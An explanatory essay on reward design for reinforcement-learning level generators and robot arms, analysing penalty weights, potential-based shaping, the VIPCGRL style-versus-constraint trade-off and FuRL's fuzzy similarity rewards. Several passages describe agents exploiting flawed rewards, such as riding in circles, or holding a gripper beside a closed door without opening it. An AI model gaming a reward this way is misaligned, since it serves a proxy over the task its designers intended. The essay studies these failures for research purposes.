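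Real maps have whole monsters. At $\lambda = 1$ the best whole number is 17, with a score of 25.66, against 24.76 for the map that meets the constraint. Going down one monster at a time shows how the exchange rate changes:

| Change in monsters | Similarity gained at $\lambda = 1$ | Constraint score lost | Worth it when $\lambda$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 19 | 1.57 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 19 to 18 | 1.30 | 1 | 0.77 |
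| 18 to 17 | 1.03 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 17 to 16 | 0.74 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 16 to 15 | 0.45 | 1 | 2.23 |
| 15 to 14 | 0.15 | 1 | 6.67 |

Losing the first monster raises the similarity most, because the map is then furthest from the references and the cosine is steepest. Losing each further monster raises it less. The map loses three monsters when $\lambda$ rises from 0.5 to 1, but none when it rises from 2.5 to 5. The whole-number threshold is also slightly higher than 0.59, because the gain shrinks a little over a full step.

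The threshold depends on how many monsters the references contain. If they had 17 instead of 14, the similarity slope at the goal would be only $0.89\lambda$, and the count would stay at 20 even at $\lambda = 1$. If they had 19, $\lambda$ could go above 3 before the count changed. A weight that is safe for one instruction can therefore break the constraint for another, even with the same encoder.

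### When a penalty holds exactly

The threshold in the example is an instance of a general result about constrained optimisation. The textbook chapter *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* covers minimising an objective subject to conditions by replacing each condition with a penalty for violating it. With an absolute-value penalty, minimising the objective plus the penalties can give the exact solution of the constrained problem, as long as the penalty's weight exceeds a finite threshold.

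That threshold is the largest Lagrange multiplier. For a single condition, the multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if the condition were relaxed slightly. In the monster example, relaxing the count would improve the cosine at a rate of 0.0565 per monster. The textbook multiplies the penalty by a weight $\mu$, whereas the map score multiplies the objective by $w$, so $\mu$ corresponds to $1/w$. The penalty is exact if $1/w > 0.0565$, which means $w < 17.7$, or $\lambda < 0.59$ as before.

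The corner at the goal makes this possible. Even the smallest violation incurs the full penalty rate of 1 per monster, so a weaker pull from the similarity reward cannot move the optimum. A squared penalty is flat at the goal, so very small violations add almost no penalty, and any steady pull moves the optimum at least a little. According to the textbook chapter, the minimum of a squared penalty is generally not the constrained solution at any positive weight.

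Replacing $|20 - m|$ with $(20 - m)^2$ in the example gives these best counts:

| | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0.1$ | 20 | 19.92 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 17.4 | 19.25 |

For a continuous count, the squared penalty is never exact, but at $\lambda = 1$ it misses the target by much less than the absolute value does, because each further missing monster adds a larger penalty than the last. For a whole-number count, the two penalties give the same result at low weights. The first missing monster adds a penalty of 1 under either, so both hold the count at exactly 20 until $\lambda$ reaches 0.64. Squaring the error might therefore be the better choice for a monster count, although the textbook result favours the absolute value.

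For embeddings of length 1, the cosine equals 1 minus half the squared distance to the reference, so it acts as a squared penalty. The combined score therefore applies an absolute penalty for missing the goal and a squared penalty for moving away from the reference, a difference that favours the constraint here. At a low similarity weight, the best map meets the goal exactly and gives up some similarity. Even at a high weight, it never exactly matches the reference if the count is continuous. At $\lambda = 6$, for example, the best map has 14.6 monsters instead of the reference's 14.

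The textbook theorem guarantees only a local optimum, meaning that no nearby map is better. Suppose the references had 50 monsters instead of 14. At the goal of 20 monsters, the angle would be 3 radians, close to the opposite direction, where the similarity is nearly flat. At $\lambda = 1$, adding one monster would cost 1 and gain only 0.57, so the constraint would look safe. But the map with 20 monsters would score −29.7, and one with 47 would score 1.7. An agent that happened to add five monsters would already score higher than at the goal, and it could keep improving from there. Checking the slope at the goal is therefore not enough when the references are far away.

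### Non-linearity alone does not create the conflict

If one map has both the best constraint score and the best similarity, it also has the best weighted sum at any positive weight, because no other map scores higher on either term. This holds even if the rewards are non-linear. In the example, if the references had 20 monsters, 20 would be the best count at every $\lambda$, even with the same cosine. The two rewards can therefore conflict over the final map only if no single map maximizes both.

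Two linear rewards can also conflict. Suppose a straight-line penalty $-k\,|14 - m|$, which is as linear as the constraint, replaces the cosine in the example. The best count is then 20 for $k$ below 1 and 14 for $k$ above 1. This conflict is more abrupt because the constraint either holds completely or fails completely. The agent in the monster example stops at 17 because the cosine is curved. The textbook chapter has a similar linear case, where the task is to minimise $x$ while keeping it at 1 or more. If the penalty weight is above 1, the answer is exactly 1; if it is below 1, $x$ falls without limit.

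*Learning Controllable Content Generators* (2021) describes "conflicting goals" of this kind in a system without embeddings. Its agents received one reward for the number of separate regions in a map and another for path length, and formulas computed both. The agents learned to make regions by laying tiles in a checkerboard pattern, which closes off single empty cells but uses up space that a long path would need.

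Curvature still decides when the constraint starts to fail and how far. There is also a limit on the damage that does not depend on curvature. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest cosine that any map can reach and the highest that a map meeting the constraint can reach. If the best-scoring map misses the goal by $d$, it must make up for this with similarity, so

$$d \le w\,\Delta$$

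In the monster example, $\Delta$ is $1 - 0.825 = 0.175$. At $w = 30$, the count can miss the target by at most 5.2 monsters, and it actually misses by 3. Because the count is a whole number, the constraint is certain to hold if $w\Delta$ is below 1. If some map with twenty monsters matches the references perfectly, $\Delta$ is zero and meeting the constraint doesn't require giving up any similarity.

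This makes $\Delta$ more useful to investigate than linearity. An enormous number of different 16 by 16 maps have exactly twenty bats, and some of them may look as human-made as the best map with fourteen, in which case the conflict is small. The conflict is probably larger when the style itself depends on the measured quantity. If human designers tend to draw paths of about 25 steps when asked for a long one, a goal of 40 will always make the map less like theirs.

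Baek and colleagues similarly suggest that human maps may express an instruction in ways that the environment's formula does not fully capture, which would give the two rewards different best maps. Of their two explanations, this one can account for a conflict on its own.

Non-linearity can also keep the agent from reaching the best map, even when both rewards peak there. Suppose the encoder places some unrelated pattern fairly close to the references. An agent that reaches this pattern may stay there, without meeting the constraint, because every small edit lowers the total reward. Discounting makes this more likely, as the rebuilding example showed. A designer could check for this problem by starting the agent from a map that scores well on both rewards. If the agent leaves that map unchanged, the rewards are probably compatible there, and the difficulty is in finding the map.

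### Why the similarity reward is not harmless guidance

The similarity reward depends on the change in a score, so it resembles a well-known method for guiding an agent without changing its goal. Adding rewards for guidance is called reward shaping, and it can lead to unintended behavior. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not penalized for driving away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

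The solution that the slides explain comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add this reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ignoring discounting, riding in a circle now earns nothing overall, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are optimal, and that no other form can guarantee this without further knowledge of the environment.

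This is again because the shaping rewards cancel, so from any state onwards they add up to minus that state's potential, whatever the agent does next. They change the value of every action in that state by the same amount, which leaves the ranking of the actions the same. This holds if the task continues forever or ends in a state with zero potential, but real training episodes often end in states with nonzero potential.

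Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the consequence for an episode that stops after $N$ steps. The total return with shaping equals the original return plus

$$\gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, but its actions determine the final state $s_N$. Grześ gives an example with two endings. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the first is worth $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so for any $\gamma$ above about 0.1 the agent prefers the ending with no reward. Setting the potential of the final state to zero in every episode fixes this.

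Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes episodes cut off by a step limit. They explain that shaping normally subtracts a state's potential in the next step. If the episode ends, there is no next step, so the agent keeps the potential of the final state. This applies to the map editor, whose episodes are cut off after 1,500 steps.

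When these conditions hold, even a poor visual reward does little lasting damage. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* tested this on simulated robot-arm tasks, using a score learned from a vision-language model's comparisons of image pairs. Adding this score directly to the task reward interfered with learning on three of five tasks, while using it as a potential set to zero at the end of each episode sped up learning on all five.

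The model's answers were no better than chance on two further tasks, but agents trained with the potential still did slightly better than those trained with the task reward alone. In another test, the agents learned to open the door even though a simulated judge gave the wrong answer every time. The guarantee covers only the optimal policies, so a bad potential could still slow training.

Baek and colleagues' similarity reward departs from this form in two ways. One is the missing discount factor. Their reward can be split into proper shaping and a remainder:

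$$c_t - c_{t-1} = (\gamma\, c_t - c_{t-1}) + (1-\gamma)\, c_t$$

The remainder rewards the agent at every step for having a map that resembles the references. At $\gamma = 0.99$, $w = 30$ and a cosine of $c = 0.8$, it is only 0.24 per step, but over a long episode the discounted sum reaches almost 24, the full value of $w\,c$.

Leaving out the discount factor does have a practical advantage. Müller and Kudenko show that proper shaping with a positive potential punishes very small improvements. At a cosine of 0.8, an edit would have to raise the cosine by at least 0.008 to earn a positive reward, and an agent that only walked to the next tile would lose reward at every step. With the simple difference, any improvement earns a positive reward and walking gives zero reward.

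The other departure is that the final state's cosine is not set to zero. Even without discounting, the agent keeps $w\,(c_T - c_0)$ at the end, so a final map that looks more human-made gets more reward. Correcting both departures would subtract all of this reward in the last step. The best policies would then be exactly those of the constraint reward alone, and a map of twenty bats scattered at random would score as high as a carefully designed one. The designer added the similarity reward to prevent this, so that reward has to act as a second goal.

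The same reasoning applies to the constraint reward, which has the same form. If a designer turned both rewards into proper shaping, every policy would earn the same total and the agent would have nothing to learn. Neither reward is guidance for the other, and the guarantee does not protect the monster count.

A reward that breaks the shaping conditions can still be useful if its best state is also the best state for the task. In *World Potential Model*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained language agents on household and science tasks in text-based simulations. A separate model, which they did not train further, rated how much of the task the agent had completed, using an ordered list of milestones ending in full completion. The rewards were differences in this rating.

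Zhao and colleagues used a smaller discount factor when adding up the rewards than in the differences, so that intermediate progress would still count. When the factor in the differences is 1, their formula gives each later state the same weight as in the map editor, $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{k-1}$ for the state $k$ steps ahead. They note that with unequal factors, the optimal policies are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. Their agents still succeeded more often than agents rewarded only for the final outcome in all six comparisons, by 3 to 8 percentage points. The rating is highest when the task is complete, so maximizing it is much less likely to conflict with the task than maximizing similarity to references that have fourteen monsters when the goal is twenty.

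## The level-generation study that named the trade-off

The references with fourteen monsters are fictional, but Baek and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real human maps. Their system, VIPCGRL, first appeared in August 2025. According to the project page, *VIPCGRL*, it grew out of a master's thesis on a problem with earlier generators, whose levels did not look human-made even when they had the right numbers.

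The study had three main predecessors, none of which rewarded style. In Khalifa and colleagues' original PCGRL, each agent learned one fixed goal and could change only 20% of the tiles during training, so that it would not draw the same map every time. *Learning Controllable Content Generators* made the desired values an input, so a designer could ask a single trained agent for different path lengths or numbers of regions. Baek and colleagues call this version CPCGRL. *IPCGRL* replaced the numeric input with text, which the language model BERT turns into an embedding. Its reward is still calculated from a number, so each phrase is assigned one. For example, "a few bats" means 10, and an "overcrowded block area" means 160 walls.

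### Human maps and a shared embedding

Four level designers supplied about 5,000 maps of 16 by 16 cells, each made to fit a written instruction. The 160 instructions cover five tasks: the number of separate regions, the length of the longest path, the number of walls, the number of bats, and the side of the map where the bats gather. Many also specify a shape or layout, as in "A few scattered bats appear" or "Micro path length using a narrow corridor". A program then converted the maps into rough grayscale sketches using edge detection, curve fitting and blurring.

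Baek and colleagues trained three encoders, for text, maps and sketches, to produce vectors in one shared space. The text encoder is a fixed CLIP encoder with one trainable layer on top. The training data also included 2,500 maps generated by IPCGRL, with labels such as "AI-style" added to their instructions. The loss is a version of InfoNCE that allows each item to have several matches. Two items match only if they share both the condition and the origin, human or AI. A human map with a few bats should therefore end up near its own instruction, its sketch and other human maps for the same condition, but far from an AI map for that condition. After training, the closest item in another format was a correct match 98% of the time.

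This gives "human-like" a rather narrow meaning. The encoder learns whatever separates four designers from one particular generator, which could be good taste or an incidental flaw such as stray single walls. Baek and colleagues mention the related limitation that the encoders stay frozen while the agent learns, so they cannot adapt to the unfamiliar, half-finished maps the agent produces along the way.

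### The experiment

Each agent learned a single task. At the start of each episode, the system drew an instruction for that task and gave the agent the instruction's text embedding along with the map. The reward was the weighted sum described earlier, with a similarity weight of $30\lambda$. Baek and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and averaged their results over five training runs. They published full results for 0.5 and 1.0, but only training curves for 0.2.

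They measured control by progress, which compares the final error with the error of the random starting map:

$$\text{progress} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{goal} - v_T}{\text{goal} - v_0}\right|$$

Here $v_0$ and $v_T$ are the measured quantity at the start and the end. If a map starts with 85 bats, about a third of its cells, and should have 20, a progress of 0.87 leaves it about 8 bats from the goal, and 0.84 about 10. An average progress of 0.87 could also mean that most maps are exactly right and a few are badly wrong. For a hard constraint, the share of maps that meet the condition would be more useful, and Khalifa and colleagues did report this share for their generators.

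The main measure of human-likeness is tile-pattern divergence, which compares how often each 2-by-2 or 3-by-3 pattern of tiles occurs in human and generated maps. Lower values mean a closer match. The second measure is the cosine similarity of map images embedded by a general-purpose image model. Diversity is the average share of cells that differ between maps for the same instruction.

| | Progress | Tile-pattern divergence | Image similarity | Diversity |
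|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 8.72 ± 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| CPCGRL (numeric input) | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 7.57 ± 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| IPCGRL | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 7.67 ± 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| VIPCGRL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 6.18 ± 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| VIPCGRL, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.84 ± 0.05 | 5.53 ± 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.41 |

Most of the gain in human-likeness came without any measured loss of control. Between IPCGRL and $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergence fell by 1.49 and progress rose by 0.01. Doubling $\lambda$ lowered the divergence by another 0.65, but progress fell by 0.04. This pattern fits the threshold in the earlier monster example.

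The comparison with IPCGRL does not isolate the effect of the similarity reward, however, because VIPCGRL also uses a different text encoder (CLIP instead of BERT) and trains its extra layers differently. An agent with VIPCGRL's encoders and $\lambda = 0$ would separate these effects, but the study did not include one. The cleanest comparison available is between $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$.

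The shared embedding also let the agents take a map or a sketch as the instruction, although they had trained only on text. Progress was lower with these inputs, between 0.67 and 0.72, while the divergence from human maps hardly changed. The divergence was again slightly lower at $\lambda = 1$ than at $\lambda = 0.5$, by 0.03 for maps and 0.02 for sketches. Because these are the same agents as in the text test, this result does not independently confirm a trade-off.

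### Was there a decline in control?

Baek and colleagues report no significant decline in progress relative to IPCGRL ($t = 0.97$, $p = 0.36$). A t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation between runs. The figures in the table give nearly the same result for $\lambda = 1$, if the spreads are standard deviations over five runs for each system:

$$t = \frac{0.87 - 0.84}{\sqrt{0.05^2/5 + 0.05^2/5}} \approx 0.95$$

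With so few runs and this much variation, progress would have had to drop by about 0.07 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.10 to a rise of 0.04, so the result is compatible with no loss of control and with a loss three times as large as the one observed. It would take roughly 45 runs per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.03.

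Baek and colleagues describe a clear trade-off between progress and human-likeness as $\lambda$ increases, but the drop from 0.88 to 0.84 is not significant by this test either ($p \approx 0.16$). There is much stronger evidence that tile patterns improved over the same step ($p \approx 0.01$). A larger similarity reward therefore almost certainly made the maps more like the designers' and probably reduced control somewhat, but these averages are not enough to establish that reduction.

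The training curves show each task separately. As $\lambda$ rose, the similarity return rose in every task. The constraint return departed most clearly from its course at $\lambda = 0.2$ in two tasks, path length and monster direction. If those two accounted for the entire drop of 0.04 in the five-task average, each would have lost about 0.10. The average may therefore understate the loss for a designer who cares about path length.

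There are plausible reasons why these two tasks suffered most. Path length was already difficult without a similarity reward. In one test, IPCGRL's agents made only 34% progress on it, compared with 22% for random edits, even though the instructions came from their training set. *Learning Controllable Content Generators* also found that control over path length weakened towards the longest paths, which agents learned late in training. When a constraint reward is hard to earn, agents may be more likely to favour a steadier reward for style. For monster direction, the instructions include requests such as bats that "cluster in the west in a radial pattern". A designer's radial pattern might extend into the other half of the map, where the constraint reward penalises bats. Baek and colleagues did not test either explanation.

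### Why the maps became less varied

Diversity fell from 0.48 with IPCGRL to about 0.40 with VIPCGRL, so two maps for the same instruction differed in about 20 fewer of their 256 cells. Any style reward should reduce diversity somewhat, because it scores some maps higher than others that meet the constraint equally well. With a constraint reward alone, all maps with exactly ten bats score the same, so the random starting map can decide which one the agent makes.

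Sampling a new human map at every step pulls the agent towards the average reference, which may add to the loss. Suppose half of the designers' maps for an instruction point in one direction in the embedding space and the other half point 80 degrees away. A map that perfectly matches one of the two styles has an average cosine similarity of 0.59, while a map halfway between them scores 0.77, although no designer drew anything like it. This would push the agent towards one compromise style per instruction.

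Keeping the same reference for a whole episode would not solve this by itself. The agent observes only the instruction and the current map, so it cannot identify the reference it has to match, and its best policy is still to aim for the average. The system would also have to give the agent the reference's embedding, which the shared space makes fairly easy.

The results fit this explanation only partly. If the pull towards an average were the main cause, doubling $\lambda$ should have reduced diversity further, but diversity rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. The encoder also learns to place human maps for the same condition close together, so the references may be much less than 80 degrees apart. Agents can also become repetitive without any references. In *PCGRL for Complex Platformers*, Wu (2026) trained level generators with handwritten rewards only, and the converged agent kept producing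 the same monotonous staircase when it always took its preferred action. Choosing actions more randomly restored the variety.

An ablation by Baek and colleagues suggests that the encoder may be another cause. They cut the text data to 25%, or the map or sketch data to 10%, retrained the encoders, and trained new agents with them. Control was mostly worse. With less text data, for example, progress was 0.06 lower for text instructions and 0.32 lower for sketches. But the tile patterns were closer to human ones in all nine comparisons, although each difference was smaller than its spread.

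Baek and colleagues attribute this to memorisation rather than to better maps. In their account, an encoder trained on too little data memorises a few patterns and the agent then repeats them, which lowers diversity and improves the human-likeness score. The ablation also covers uniformity, a measure of how evenly an encoder spreads its embeddings over all directions. An encoder that crowds many different human maps into a few directions gives the agent a narrow target. If their explanation is right, the tile-pattern score is also a proxy, because an agent can improve it by copying a small part of what the designers do.

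### What people saw

The user study tests human-likeness more independently. In 30-minute sessions, 26 people rated maps for a selection of 20 instructions on a seven-point scale. VIPCGRL, at $\lambda = 1$, scored 3.41 for resemblance to the human maps, against 2.90 for IPCGRL and 2.81 for CPCGRL. These ratings support the automatic measures, although 3.41 is below the middle of the scale.

The raters also judged how well the maps followed the text. VIPCGRL scored 4.25 and IPCGRL 4.06, although VIPCGRL had scored slightly lower on the progress measure. The difference of 0.19 is only about a quarter of the spread between ratings, so it is weak evidence that VIPCGRL followed the text better. But the raters did not notice a serious loss of compliance.

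One explanation is that progress is only a proxy for what an instruction means. For "A few scattered bats appear", the constraint reward counts the bats but doesn't measure whether they are scattered. The designers' maps for this instruction presumably scatter them, so the similarity reward can teach the agent to scatter them too. A rater might prefer a map with twelve scattered bats to one with exactly ten in a clump.

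The target numbers don't match the words very well either. *Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a related project from the same laboratory, lists "several bats" as 70 and "a substantial number of monsters" as 50. Few people would read the words that way, so an agent that missed such a target could easily be closer to what the writer meant.

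The other explanation is that good looks influence people's judgement of compliance. Bhaumik, Togelius and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Local Constraints for Reinforcement-Learned Content Generators*, found signs of this with levels for the puzzle game Lode Runner. They showed 18 people pictures of levels and asked which looked more playable. Wave Function Collapse, a method that copies local tile patterns from human-made levels, produced levels that looked good, but fewer than 2% passed an automated test of whether a player could reach all the gold. Levels from an ordinary PCGRL agent passed 15% of the time but looked messy, and people did not rate them as more playable than the Wave Function Collapse levels.

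However, the automated test in that study ignores the player's ability to dig, and only about 23% of the original Lode Runner levels pass it. Some of the levels it rejected may have been playable, as the participants thought. So there are good reasons to distrust both the raters and the metric, and we cannot tell from the ratings in Baek and colleagues' study which was more accurate.

### Conflict or complement

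Baek and colleagues view the similarity reward differently in the two explanations for the trade-off discussed earlier. In their discussion, they blame the mismatch between a linear and a non-linear reward and connect it with the problem of "fuzzy" rewards. In an appendix, they suggest that the environment's formula may miss part of what an instruction means, and they describe the similarity reward "not as a conflicting signal, but as an essential component" of the reward.

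Both interpretations can be right, since two rewards may be highest for different maps even if each captures something the designer wants. But they lead to different conclusions about a lower constraint score. The lower score is a real loss if the formula measures the right thing. If the formula misses part of the meaning, the map may be just as good or better, and tuning $\lambda$ to restore the score could make the map worse.

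A fairly easy way to test the appendix's explanation is to apply the formula to the designers' own maps. If the human maps for "moderate path length" have paths far from the target number, the formula doesn't match how the designers read the instruction, and that mismatch alone will make the similarity reward pull the agent off target. If the human maps hit their targets, the appendix's explanation is much weaker, and the cause is more likely to be the encoder or the training. Baek and colleagues have released their code and dataset, so other researchers could run this check for each task, perhaps starting with path length and monster direction.

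### Does direction matter more than meeting the condition?

Baek and colleagues argue more broadly that in co-creation, where a person and a program make something together, the "directional alignment" of the AI's behaviour "can be more important than constraint satisfaction optimality". In other words, working towards what the designer wants can matter more than getting as close as possible to a target number.

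This is quite plausible for a designer who asks for "a few bats" and then keeps editing the map. Removing two bats takes seconds, while making a lifeless map look designed could take much longer. But the experiment does not test the claim. Participants rated finished maps and did not build any with the agent, so the study has no data on how much editing the maps needed or whether designers would accept the errors. *Learning Controllable 3D Level Generators* (2022) describes user control as "indispensable" for co-creative generators, and designers might well agree if they had to check the number of bats after every suggestion.

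The argument is much weaker when the condition is a real requirement. Khalifa and colleagues' Zelda levels need exactly one player, one key and one door, and the player must be able to reach the key and then the door. A level without a key is unplayable, however good it looks. Villanueva Aylagas, Bergdahl and colleagues (2024) write in *Improving Conditional Level Generation using Automated Validation in Match-3 Games* that generative models show great potential in game production, but that the validity of the levels they generate is unreliable. Match-3 games are puzzles in which players line up matching pieces, and a studio cannot ship a level that breaks the rules.

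A designer may also be unable to see that a requirement has failed. In Wu's platform levels, a character has to jump between ledges, and a layout that looks fine can be impossible to finish, perhaps because one gap is slightly too wide. Finding that gap could mean playing the whole level. When small errors take this much work to correct, there is much less reason to tolerate them.

Requirements also tend to come in groups, but each VIPCGRL agent handles one measured condition. Kim and colleagues extended IPCGRL to instructions with two or three conditions, such as a long path with few bats, and improved control by 13.2% on average. They combined the constraint rewards in a weighted sum, with no reward for style. Adding a similarity reward to that sum would probably worsen the trade-off, because the conditions already compete.

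Two of the 2026 studies avoid this trade-off between style and playability. Bhaumik and colleagues restrict the agent to tile patterns found in human levels and reward it only for playability. Wu generates many varied levels and discards those that a simulated player cannot finish. Neither study varies the weight of a similarity reward, so neither shows whether the small drop in progress that Baek and colleagues reported would persist with more runs.

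## Fuzzy rewards and false positives

The term "fuzzy reward", which Baek and colleagues use in discussing their trade-off, comes from *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training simulated robot arms. *FuRL* calls a similarity reward fuzzy when it captures the general meaning of a task but gets some details wrong. In the paper's experiments, the arm's success often depended on those details.

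### What a fuzzy reward looks like

One of the tasks was to open a door. An expert policy moves the gripper to the handle and pulls. The agent trained with the similarity reward moved its gripper straight to where it would have ended up after opening the door, without touching the handle. It stayed there and never opened the door during training. In another task, closing a window, the agent brought the gripper close to the window but again missed the handle.

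Fu and colleagues also compared the rewards from 50 episodes by an expert with those from 50 episodes by a partly trained agent that never succeeded. The two sets of reward curves overlapped heavily. Some of the failing agent's states earned at least as much reward as the expert received at the moment of success.

A frozen encoder gives the same image the same wrong score every time, so these errors don't average out over repeated visits as random noise would, although several papers call them noisy. If a reward is typically off by 0.2 at random, its mean over 100 visits is off by only about 0.02. With a frozen encoder, an error of 0.2 stays at 0.2, and the agent can learn to go wherever the error raises its reward.

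Fu and colleagues' sparse task reward is 1 when the arm succeeds and 0 otherwise. Unlike the similarity reward, it is always right, but an agent that has never succeeded learns nothing from it. They added the similarity reward to give such an agent something to learn from.

Fuzziness is also different from non-linearity. The following numbers are invented, but they follow the door example:

| Situation | Linear reward | Curved reward | Fuzzy reward |
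|---|---|---|---|
| Arm at its starting position | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gripper on the handle | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Door open | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Door closed, gripper where an open door would leave it | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |

The curved reward still ranks the four situations correctly, but the fuzzy reward ranks the useless final position above holding the handle. To improve from that position, the agent would have to go back to the handle and receive less reward for a while.

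"Fuzzy" has an unrelated meaning in fuzzy logic, where a statement such as "the drone is far from the gate" can be partly true. *Fuzzy Logic Theory-based Adaptive Reward Shaping for Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARS)* (Şahin, Dang and colleagues, 2026) uses handwritten rules of this kind to reward a racing drone for flying fast far from a gate and slowly near it. The reward changes smoothly with distance and speed, and a designer can read exactly what behavior is rewarded, which nobody can do with an embedding.

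### Repairing the reward during training

Fu and colleagues add the two rewards in the usual way, $r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \rho\, r_t^{\text{sim}}$, with $\rho = 0.05$. The similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the current image and a short instruction such as "Open a drawer." Most of the embeddings come from LIV, a vision-language model designed for robotics. Their method then changes both the similarity reward and the way the agent explores.

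To correct the reward, they leave LIV frozen and attach a small two-layer network, called a projection head, to its image encoder and another to its text encoder. Each head transforms its encoder's embedding, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two outputs. Training only the heads takes much less compute than retraining the whole model.

The heads learn from pairs of images in which one should score higher than the other. If image $a$ should beat image $b$, the loss is

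$$\ell(a, b) = \max\big(0,\; r^{\text{sim}}(b) - r^{\text{sim}}(a) + \delta\big)$$

where the margin $\delta$ is 0.1. Suppose a successful image scores 0.25 and a failed one 0.30. The loss is 0.15, and it reaches zero only when the successful image leads by at least 0.1. The loss does not care how high either score is.

The system chooses pairs differently after its first success. Before then, it has only failed episodes, so it compares their images with an image of the goal and ranks the closer ones higher. Once it has some successes, it ranks images from successful episodes above images from failed ones. Within a successful episode, it ranks each image above the one from ten steps earlier.

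The agent still has to reach a first success, even when the similarity reward keeps it beside a closed door. To help it do so, Fu and colleagues train a second agent on the task reward alone and let the two take turns, a method they call relay. At the start of each episode, the system picks a number of steps between 50 and 200, and the agents swap control each time that many steps have passed. Both learn from the combined experience. If the main agent gets stuck, its partner gets no similarity reward for staying there and may move the arm somewhere useful. The relay stops after the agents have collected 2,500 samples from successful episodes.

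Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-world, a standard set of simulated robot-arm problems, with five training runs per task. The table gives average success rates at the end of training:

| Task | Task reward alone | Similarity added | Similarity and relay | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
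| Press a button | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Reach a position | 60% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a puck to a goal | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up a puck and place it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 37% | 28% | 54% | 76% |

Similarity alone scored 0% on every task, with or without goal-baseline regularisation. Rocamonde and colleagues had much more success with their kneeling robot, but a pose is visible in a single image, and a lenient rater can accept it without checking small details. Adding similarity to the task reward lowered the average from 37% to 28%. It lowered performance most on the door and window tasks, where the arm has to move a handle. It helped with reaching a position, which mostly requires getting the gripper to roughly the right place.

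More than half of the improvement from 28% to 76% came from the relay, which gives the agent a way to escape a bad reward but doesn't correct the reward. The projection heads and their ranking losses added the other 22 points. Without the relay, the agent failed completely at pressing the button and opening the door, because it never collected the successes needed to train the heads.

The pretrained model helped. When Fu and colleagues removed its embeddings and kept the rest of the method, the agent did worse than with the full method but still better than with the task reward alone. The method also worked with CLIP in place of LIV, raising the average from 38% to 70%. The gain was smaller when the goal moved between episodes, with the full method reaching 65% and the task reward alone reaching 50%.

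No method solved peg insertion or pick-and-place. Both tasks require the arm to grasp an object and then carry it, and Fu and colleagues attribute the failure to this combination of subtasks under a sparse reward. Without a first success, most of their ranking losses have no data. In the puck task, the trained arm never learned to grasp the object and pushed it along instead, which worked 80% of the time with a fixed goal but only 6% with changing goals.

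Tuning the weighting coefficient $\rho$ could not solve the problem alone. Fu and colleagues varied it on two tasks, opening a drawer and pressing a button, and published only the training curves. Large values usually led to poor performance because the similarity reward distracted the agent from the task, while small values could make learning slow or unreliable.

Some arithmetic suggests why the agent can get stuck even when $\rho$ is small. At $\rho = 0.05$, an extra 0.1 of cosine adds 0.005 to the reward per step, or a discounted total of 0.5 if the agent keeps it forever at a discount factor of 0.99. A single success reward of 1 is worth more than that if it is less than about 70 steps away, so an agent that knew how to open the door would probably do so. The agent beside the closed door has never found out that success is rewarded. In the constructed monster example, by contrast, the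 agent could know every map's reward and still choose seventeen monsters over twenty. Lowering the weight far enough fixes the monster example, but an agent that has not discovered success also needs help finding it.

### Non-linearity or bad embeddings?

Fu and colleagues attribute the fuzzy reward problem to domain shift, meaning that the robot images differ from the images the model learned from, and to a mismatch between the image and text embeddings. Baek and colleagues cite them for the discussion of this problem but write that it "arises from non-linear semantic rewards", although Fu and colleagues do not present non-linearity as a cause.

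Their results fit the idea of bad embeddings much better than the idea that curvature is the main problem. The repaired reward is still a cosine, and the projection heads make it depend on the image in an even more complicated way. The ranking loss enforces only the right order of progress, not equal rewards for equal steps. If curvature were the main problem, this repair would probably not have helped much, but it raised the success rate from 54% to 76% with the relay already in place.

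The evidence for domain shift is thinner. LIV was designed for robotics, so it should have had less trouble with robot images than CLIP. Yet agents trained with the task reward and unrepaired LIV similarity succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 38% for unrepaired CLIP similarity. With five runs per task, this difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that a model closer to robotics removes the problem. Some evidence suggests a mismatch on the text side. On the two tasks where Fu and colleagues varied the instruction, a more detailed text such as "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" sped up learning, and the meaningless text "None" usually did poorly.

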